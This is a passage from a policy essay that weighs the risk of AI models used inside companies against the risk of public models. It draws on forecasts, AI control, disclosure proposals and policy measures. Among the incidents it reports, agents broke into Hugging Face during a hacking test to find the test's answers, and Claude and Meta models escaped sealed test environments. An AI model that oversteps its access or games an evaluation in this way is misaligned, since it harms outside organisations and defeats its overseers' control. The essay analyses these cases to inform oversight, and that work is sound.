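The chance that control would fail can matter more than timing, though it gets less attention. In their debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo more than 50%. With the same invented harms and Erdil's forecast, internal risk exceeds public risk only if control would fail in more than 45% of explosions. At 50%, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, that threshold falls to 18%. Their disagreement therefore changes which risk is larger only if the true failure rate lies between 18% and 45%. Evidence about how well companies control their models could therefore be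 more useful than another forecast of when AI will take over research.

### Where the formula is too simple

Public risk, *P*, won't stay at 10 if companies release much stronger models. Where an explosion is likely, tripling *P* to 30 still leaves it below the internal risk of 37, but quadrupling it to 40 puts it above.

Public risk can also rise without any release by the leading companies, because developers of downloadable models catch up. According to the Center for AI Safety, AISI found in 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Defenders get better models too, so public risk may rise less than the models'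 abilities do.

The formula also assigns every harm to one side, although some harms begin inside a company and end outside it. A model might introduce a flaw into its successor's training that hurts customers a year later. Thieves might steal unreleased weights and use them to attack the public. Suppose 3 of the 10 units of public risk begin this way. Counting them as internal raises *B* to 4 and lowers *P* to 7, which moves the break-even point from 9% to 3%. Someone who expects late automation would then find the two risks nearly equal, at 6.5 and 7, without changing any forecast. When deciding where to put safeguards, it makes sense to count such harms as internal, because checks at release can't undo a theft and might miss the flaw.

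### When a huge harm outweighs every forecast

Some people think that losing control of AI could cause human extinction, and they count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even point falls to 0.09%, and even the person who expects late automation gets an internal risk of 251. Internal risk is then far above public risk under all three forecasts, so this choice of *L* determines the result whichever of them is used.

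In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their main complaint is that the probabilities have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid from physics and the record of smaller ones, but forecasters have nothing comparable for a catastrophe caused by AI.

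The estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with excellent forecasting records. These figures cover every kind of AI use, so they are too broad for *p*, but they show how much the comparison depends on *L*. They give internal risks of 4 and 1.4 if *L* is 100, both below public risk, and 301 and 39 if *L* is 10,000, both above it.

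Track records can't show which forecasters to trust on such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the flaw. They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

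One reply is that society routinely acts on much smaller probabilities. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that pilots train for engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours. Astronomers look for planet-killing asteroids, although the chance of a collision is at most about one in a million per century. Lewis suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk above one in a million as Pascalian.

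Another reply counts only the benefits to people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he modeled, the benefits of reducing AI risk justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

Both replies show that a 1% risk isn't too small to matter, but not that the risk is 1%. Estimates for engine failures and asteroids rest on data that AI forecasters lack. That lack of data is no reason to set *p* at zero, though, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. A reasonable compromise is to state *L* openly and check whether a decision would change if *L* were smaller. If a burdensome measure makes sense only when *L* is 10,000, its supporters are relying more on a view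 about the value of the future than on what they know about AI research.

### What remains if progress is slow

If an uncontrolled takeoff is impossible, internal risk is just *B*. The best public evidence on *B* is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for the test's answers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

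Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on the incident, later updated, that it had never meant to release this model. A policy of testing models shortly before release would therefore not have covered it. METR had warned about this gap in January 2025.

The model also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, partly because the company wanted to measure the model's full hacking ability. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day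 before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Other companies found similar cases when they looked. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several Claude models had hacked into three organizations from supposedly sealed test environments, beginning as early as April. Meta later found that its models had done the same.

These incidents show that *B* is above zero, and that the same model can be much more dangerous in a company's test environment than when customers use it. They do not show that internal risk exceeds public risk, because the damage appears to have been limited and nobody has compared it with the harm that people do with public models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part in the Hugging Face attack, so some of the ability involved was available to customers.

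The attack is also weak evidence about whether AI research will accelerate, but it is better evidence about whether a company would keep control if it did. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized behavior in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. A company that missed such a warning for weeks at the pace of mid-2026 would have less time to catch one during an intelligence explosion.

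Internal use can also make public use safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff limited access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring access. If the company had released the model at once, customers might have been the first to discover the failures. A rule that minimized internal use would give up this benefit.

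### Why new data may not end the dispute

Better evidence about *p* seems to be the obvious remedy. In July 2025, CSET brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half to work out what that evidence might be. They disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should begin.

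*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on the workshop, explains why data alone may not bring the two sides together. Models at the time were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that they would soon catch up. Likewise, when AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the remaining tasks, while those who expect slow progress think AI is using up the easy ones and will soon stall.

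In a scenario that Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", AI keeps taking over research tasks, but researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do. At first, this would look like the beginning of an explosion, because AI would do a growing share of the old tasks and research would speed up. Recording what human researchers spend their time on would help tell the two apart. If they keep moving to new kinds of work, an explosion is less likely than if they run out of things to do.

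The workshop's participants rated three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers at the companies. All three showed weaknesses in 2026. The AI Futures Project lost confidence in task length as an indicator, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace depended heavily on the method it used, and METR gave little weight to staff polls about productivity.

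Toner and colleagues considered three other indicators just as valuable but harder to collect: AI's performance on messy tasks with unclear goals, its ability to pick up new skills while working, and the size and complexity of the tasks companies hand over to it. They also listed the gap between internal and public models, which companies could easily report.

Companies could record more than this about how automation affects oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that they start by recording what they allow AI systems to do, how researchers spend their time and how much AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. Governments could confidentially collect some of the figures, including the number of times AI systems subverted their developers' work, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

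Someone would still have to decide how to act on the numbers, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it is unclear which values would indicate excessive risk. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is a partial answer, but it covers only speed, not whether staff still understand the work.

Data could still settle part of the dispute. If AI research were fully automated early, people who expected that to happen late would be wrong, whatever they think about an intelligence explosion. It will remain unclear whether the gains then compound until companies run the kinds of experiments Ho and Whitfill propose or the acceleration begins.

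### What companies could disclose

Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four that they think would be valuable to outsiders without burdening companies much:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
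- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to its internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The answers would help estimate the terms in the formula. Those about monitoring and safeguards would help estimate *B* and the chance that control fails. The difference between internal and public models shows how well outsiders could defend themselves, and the share of changes that humans review shows how much of the research they still oversee.

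Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. This would reduce the main drawbacks of disclosure, since a full public account could reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a company's safeguards. News that one company had moved most of its computing power to internal research might also push its rivals to do the same. A less obvious drawback is that a company that must publish its failures may stop looking for them.

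Outsiders would also need a way to check the answers, because a company could understate its risks. METR has shown that such checks are possible. In 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a joint assessment in which METR could examine the strongest models they were using internally.

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. But IFP notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress since July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

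A strict legal duty to disclose could lead AI companies to share less. Some participants with government experience at CSET's workshop said that companies were willing to share information informally. If the law prescribed exactly what to disclose, companies might let their lawyers decide what to say. IFP would therefore require companies to disclose risk management and incidents, but let them decide whether to publish technical data on how fast AI is progressing. That division works for slow progress but less well for detecting an explosion, because an explosion would appear first in the technical data, and a company would have the most to lose by publishing them just as it pulled ahead.

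### Which measures are worth paying for now

To choose a policy, a government needs to know whether the harm a measure prevents outweighs its downsides, not which risk is larger. With the original numbers, monitoring that halves *B* prevents 0.5 units of harm at any value of *p*, so it is worth having under every forecast if its downsides amount to less than 0.5 units. A limit on research that halves *p* prevents 1.25 units if *p* is 2.5%, and 18 if *p* is 36%. If delaying new medicines and other benefits is a loss of 5 units, the limit is worthwhile only when *p* is above 10%.

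IFP applies similar reasoning to a July 2026 call by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies for the means to pace automated AI development deliberately. It finds good evidence that companies are moving towards full automation, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore looks for measures that have small downsides, or that have clear benefits even if automation and its risks prove unlikely. The measures should also target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalizing the most cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator whose powers others could easily misuse.

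IFP adds a political argument that may appeal to skeptics. If a serious accident catches the government unprepared, the public will demand quick action, which could lead to a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centers.

Several of its 23 proposed measures are cheap by government standards. It recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. A national early-warning system for new pathogens would cost $80 million a year. Together, these would cost less than a thousandth of Jones's 1% of GDP in the United States, so the case for them doesn't depend on his estimate of the risk.

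The table sorts the main proposals by whether they would be worth adopting under a forecast of slow progress and under one in which an intelligence explosion is likely.

| Measure | Slow progress | Explosion likely |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor internal tests and agents, with authority to stop them | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious internal incidents and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Deliver security fixes faster and detect new diseases earlier | Yes | Yes |
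| Draw up emergency plans and study how to verify agreements | Yes, at modest cost | Yes |
| Protect all frontier models from theft by the most capable states | Doubtful | Yes |
| Move computing power from AI research to safety work by law | No | Yes |
| Limit or halt capabilities research | No | Yes, if control is unreliable |

The first three measures reduce kinds of harm that have already occurred or that don't depend on automated research, and the third would add to the resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want. Months-long waiting periods before a model can help to build its successor are harder to assess, because if progress is slow they prevent little harm but also have little downside.

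The right amount to spend on protecting model weights depends on the forecast. IFP cites an estimate by the research institute RAND that a small demonstration data center with very strong security would cost $37–50 million, and a larger one $277–345 million. Building one is a sensible precaution under any forecast. Moving all frontier research into such facilities would cost far more and slow the work, which would be hard to justify unless the weights were about to become as valuable as a fully automated research staff.

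Some of IFP's other proposals are better suited to slow progress. It wants Congress to speed up the construction of power lines and data centers, partly to extend America's lead over China and gain time for managing risks. If progress is slow, more computing power mainly means more useful AI. If an intelligence explosion is near, the added computing power could ease a chip shortage that might otherwise limit the acceleration. The extra lead would then reduce risk only if companies used the time to make their models safer.

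IFP suggests agreeing in advance on conditions for the expensive measures. The government would define which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety research, defenses against AI attacks or new products. Skeptics who expect no company to cross a threshold would give up little by accepting the rule, and people who expect an explosion would have a commitment in place before it starts.

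It is hard to set a threshold that triggers a response in time. People can disagree about a threshold even when they have the data, as METR and Anthropic did over a roughly twofold speed-up. Companies and governments would need to decide beforehand what to measure, who measures it and how long an acceleration must last before it counts. They would also have to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, because very fast research could produce years of ordinary progress between two quarterly reports.
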